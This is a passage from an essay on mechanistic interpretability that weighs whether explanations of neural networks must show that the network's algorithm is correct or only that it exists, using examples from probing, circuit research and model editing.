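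The scores have some practical value, since networks that did better on the probe also learned to answer other questions about the Othello board more easily, such as which player has more pieces. But the probe involves further training, which changes a network's weights, so it shows how the network learns and gives only indirect evidence of what it was computing before. A network might keep track of the board and still fail to use that information in a new task. The probe can compare two descriptions of the problem, but Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that researchers must specify a candidate before they can test it.

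### The case for doing without

Some researchers would respond to these difficulties by dropping the correctness claim. Love, a psychologist, argues that the study of the mind should start from Marr's algorithmic level, which describes the steps the mind carries out. In Love's view, theories based only on goals and environments leave out evidence from reaction times, child development and the brain, so too many of them fit the remaining data. People also fall short of the ideal for reasons other than limited capacity, and in some tasks more thinking makes their decisions worse. A theory of the steps makes more predictions, and researchers can later compare it with several accounts of what would be optimal.

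Love's main example is a study in which people learned to sort items by a rule that had exceptions. Researchers fitted a model of the learning process to people's choices and used it to calculate how familiar each item should seem on each trial. They found that activity in a part of the brain involved in memory rose and fell with the model's values, and they could show this without needing to know the best possible way to sort the items.

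Some interpretability researchers hold a similar view. Neel Nanda, first author of the modular addition study, argues for *pragmatic* interpretability, which means working on real models and judging progress by measurable results even when understanding is partial. Leo Gao defends a more ambitious programme of looking for circuits that are both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. He hopes that deeper understanding will still apply when models change. Neither programme, as they describe it, depends on showing that a circuit computes the right function.

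Predicting and controlling a network mostly doesn't require showing that its algorithm is correct. Someone who knows that "@@" disturbs Claude 3.5 Haiku's count of characters can predict a misplaced line break without a theory of where lines ought to break. When attempts at control fail, it is often because researchers don't understand the mechanism. Vilas and colleagues describe a study in which researchers located the layers that carried a fact, but editing those layers did not reliably change the fact. The researchers knew where the information was, but not what the layers did with it.

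But people who don't claim correctness still need some idea of the problem being solved. Love argues that an imagined scanner that records every neuron at every moment would not by itself show anyone how to teach children or treat depression. Interpretability researchers already have the equivalent for neural networks. Vilas and colleagues note that neuroscientists had long known which brain circuits process speech, but understood what the parts did only after working out what steps the task might require.

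Judging a model by its results also requires deciding which results are good. A pragmatist who reduces a model's error rate has adopted a specification, even if it is only a benchmark's answer key. But the pragmatist gives up the argument that the model's procedure will keep meeting that specification on untested inputs.

### Which uses need the stronger claim?

How much that matters depends on what people want from the explanation.

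| Use | Existence claim | Correctness claim |
|---|---|---|
| Predict what a network will do on unusual inputs | Needed | Not needed |
| Change one behaviour by editing the responsible parts | Needed | Not needed |
| Find inputs on which the network will fail | Very helpful | Only an agreed standard of failure |
| Learn a new method from a network and use it elsewhere | Not needed | Needed, for the method |
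| Rely on answers that nobody can check | Needed, if the case rests on the mechanism | Needed |

An example may help explain the fourth row. Suppose researchers study a network that sorts lists and get an idea for a faster sorting method. If they can prove that the method works, it doesn't matter whether the network uses it.

An engineer may want to prove that a repair changes a network's answers on one kind of input and leaves every other answer as it was. That proof only compares the new network with the old one, so nobody has to decide whether the old answers were right. Proving that a network never gives harmful advice on some set of questions is more demanding, because someone first has to define harmful advice and defend the definition.

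The stronger claim matters most in the last row. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* names medicine and autonomous systems as areas where users need strong guarantees of correctness. If a doctor reviews every dose that a network recommends, the hospital can manage with a record of past accuracy and a list of known failures. Without that review, it needs a reason to expect right answers for patients unlike those in the tests. A faithful account of the network's procedure provides that reason only if someone has also shown that the procedure suits those patients.
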